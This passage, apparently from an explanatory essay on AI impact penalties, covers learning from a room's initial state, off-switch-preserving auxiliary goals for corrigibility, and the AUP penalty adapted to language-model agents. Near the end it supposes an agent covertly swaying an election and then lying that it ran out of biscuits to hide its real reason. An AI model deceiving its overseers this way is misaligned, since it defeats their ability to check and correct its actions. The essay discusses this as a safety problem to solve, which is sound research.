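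The robot failed to avoid the distant vase because Alice had no reason to walk near it, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it learned to avoid it. A larger gap is that the method can miss things people need but did not arrange. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of human action, not because of it. The reasoning that lets a robot ignore rain would therefore also let it ignore the climate, and a data-centre system that learned only in this way might not learn to avoid causing an ice age.

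The method also needs a model of how the room works and a list of features chosen by a person, who included broken vases but not air molecules. If every molecule were a feature, the robot could still find that most of them reveal nothing about Alice, but the algorithm enumerates every state, so the calculation would be far too large.

### Hand-picked goals and evaluators' scores

Designers who mainly want to keep control of an agent could use a much shorter list of auxiliary goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes goals such as a working off-switch or an intact power supply. Its penalty averages each goal over the agent's beliefs about the world before taking the difference, so a storm the agent can't foresee doesn't affect the penalty unless the action changes the odds of damage to the switch. This approach requires very little knowledge of human values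 but, like the goal of staying switched on, doesn't protect a vase or a city with no influence on the agent.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati adapt the AUP penalty to language-model agents. They keep its form but replace attainable utilities with scores from evaluators, such as smaller models or simple safety checks. Fine physical details affect this penalty only if they affect an evaluator's score.

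### The dispute over independence from human values

An impact penalty was attractive partly because it seemed to need no theory of what people want. Most of these proposals give up that advantage, so Filan's objection that the designers might as well teach the machine human values and drop the penalty applies again. Rohin Shah described the problem as a conflict between objectivity (independence from human values), safety and usefulness. With a very high λ, almost any auxiliary goals provide objectivity and safety, but the agent does nothing. Shah hadn't proved that the three conflict, but Krakovna told Filan that she largely agreed.

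She answered the objection by arguing that designing a penalty only has to be easier than learning human values in full. In 2019 she cited learning from the initial state as a method that plausibly met this standard, since it needed no human input beyond the state of the room. That understates the human input, because people also wrote the list of features.

The AUP formula itself provides a better argument for her position. Suppose the designers know that people care whether a vase is whole or broken, but not which people prefer. They can include one goal that rewards a whole vase and another that rewards a broken one. With γ = 0.99, breaking the vase lowers the first goal's attainable utility from 100 to 1 and raises the second's only from 98 to 99, because a robot that spares the vase can still break it on the next step. The penalty is about 50% of SCALE. With λ = 0.67, it subtracts 0.34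 from the robot's reward, far more than the 0.036 the robot gains from the shortcut. The designers need to know which differences matter, but they don't need to know which side of each difference is better or how to trade one difference against another, as they would if they had to learn values in full.

Knowing which differences matter can still be hard, as the example of the treasured bath water showed. The saving also shrinks when a task is supposed to change people's lives. Filan's example was an AI that finds a cure for cancer, after which people live longer and do many things they otherwise wouldn't have. Suppose the auxiliary goals reward patients' survival, and the cure raises their chance of surviving from 20% to 90%. A penalty that compares this with a long period of inaction would be 3.5 times SCALE. With λ = 0.67, it would subtract 2.3 from the agent's reward, more than the 1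 it earns for the task. The designers would have to tell the agent that these effects are welcome. Krakovna suggested resetting the baseline once the agent completes its task, but called this a bit of a hack and agreed that it might need more information about human preferences.

She also told Filan that she was still unsure whether a penalty should cover butterfly effects, because either penalizing or ignoring them could give an agent bad incentives. She tentatively thought that an agent shouldn't cause even beneficial ones, because people couldn't understand what it was doing. If an agent tried to swing an election by serving apricots to someone who wanted biscuits, people could ask why it chose apricots. She thought rewarding agents for behaving in ways people can understand might discourage such plans. But an agent could claim that it had run out of biscuits, so people would need some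 way to check its real reason.
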